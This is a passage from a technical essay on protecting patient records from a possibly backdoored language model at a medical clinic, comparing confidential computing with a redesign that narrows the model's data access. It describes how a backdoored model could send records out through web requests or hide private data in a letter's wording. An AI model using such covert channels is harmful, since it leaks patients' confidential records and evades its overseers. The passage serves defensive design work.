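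Protected hardware is useful if the clinic rents a machine to run its model. It does not restrict the model, which has to read the records unencrypted to write a letter. If the model can make web requests, a backdoored one can send the records out from inside the protected hardware. The signed statement, like a file hash, identifies the weights but does not show that they are harmless. The hardware also does not fully protect the records from the machine's operator, since researchers have broken several versions of this protection, some by tampering with the hardware.

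If the clinic keeps the model on a server in its own building, confidential computing adds little. It could protect the records from a dishonest technician, but the supplier's fine-tuning is the larger concern here.

### The clinic after the redesign

The redesigned clinic gives each letter its own records session, which has no network connection and cannot run commands. Ordinary software does the jobs that used to require broad access.

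| Data flow | Before | After | What the clinic loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | The model can look up any patient | Software supplies selected fields for one patient | Doctors sometimes have to add a missing fact |
| Names and addresses | The model reads them | The model reads codes, and software restores the real values | Some awkward wording to correct |
| Memory notes | All sessions share one store | Each patient has a separate store | The model cannot apply a note from one patient to another |
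| Passwords | The server's settings contain them | A broker holds them | Staff have another program to maintain |
| Drug guidance | The model searches the web | The model reads a local copy | Guidance may be a week old |
| Addresses of other practices | The model searches the web | Software uses a local directory | Staff have to keep it up to date |
| Other web searches | The model writes the query | A doctor types it into a separate session | Extra time, and some useful searches never happen |
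| Letters | A doctor reads and sends them | A doctor reads and sends them | Nothing |

No one has measured how much this redesign would reduce the model's usefulness in a real clinic. The loss should be small for routine letters and larger for open-ended work, such as investigating an unusual combination of symptoms, where it would help the model to search with the patient's details in view. The clinic does not need a full information-flow system for letters, because the software can fix the steps and the recipient in advance. It would need one if it later let the model send emails or book appointments.

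The remaining channel for leaks is the letters. Sending them is part of the clinic's work, and a backdoored model could still hide private data in their wording. FIDES and CaMeL do not prevent this because they let a model write text for a permitted recipient without checking which facts its word choices encode. Having a second model paraphrase the letters would help, but it could introduce errors.

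The redesign reduces how much private data the model can hide in a letter. The model's context contains no passwords or notes about other patients. When it writes to an employer about sick leave, it has only the dates and a code for the patient's name, so it cannot reveal the patient's antidepressant, openly or in hidden form, unless it memorised that fact during fine-tuning. A hospital letter needs much more of the record, but the hospital is entitled to most of it, and an attacker would have to obtain the letter to read anything hidden in it.

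Documents that will be published need stricter treatment. For its annual report, the clinic can calculate the totals with ordinary software and give the model only those figures.
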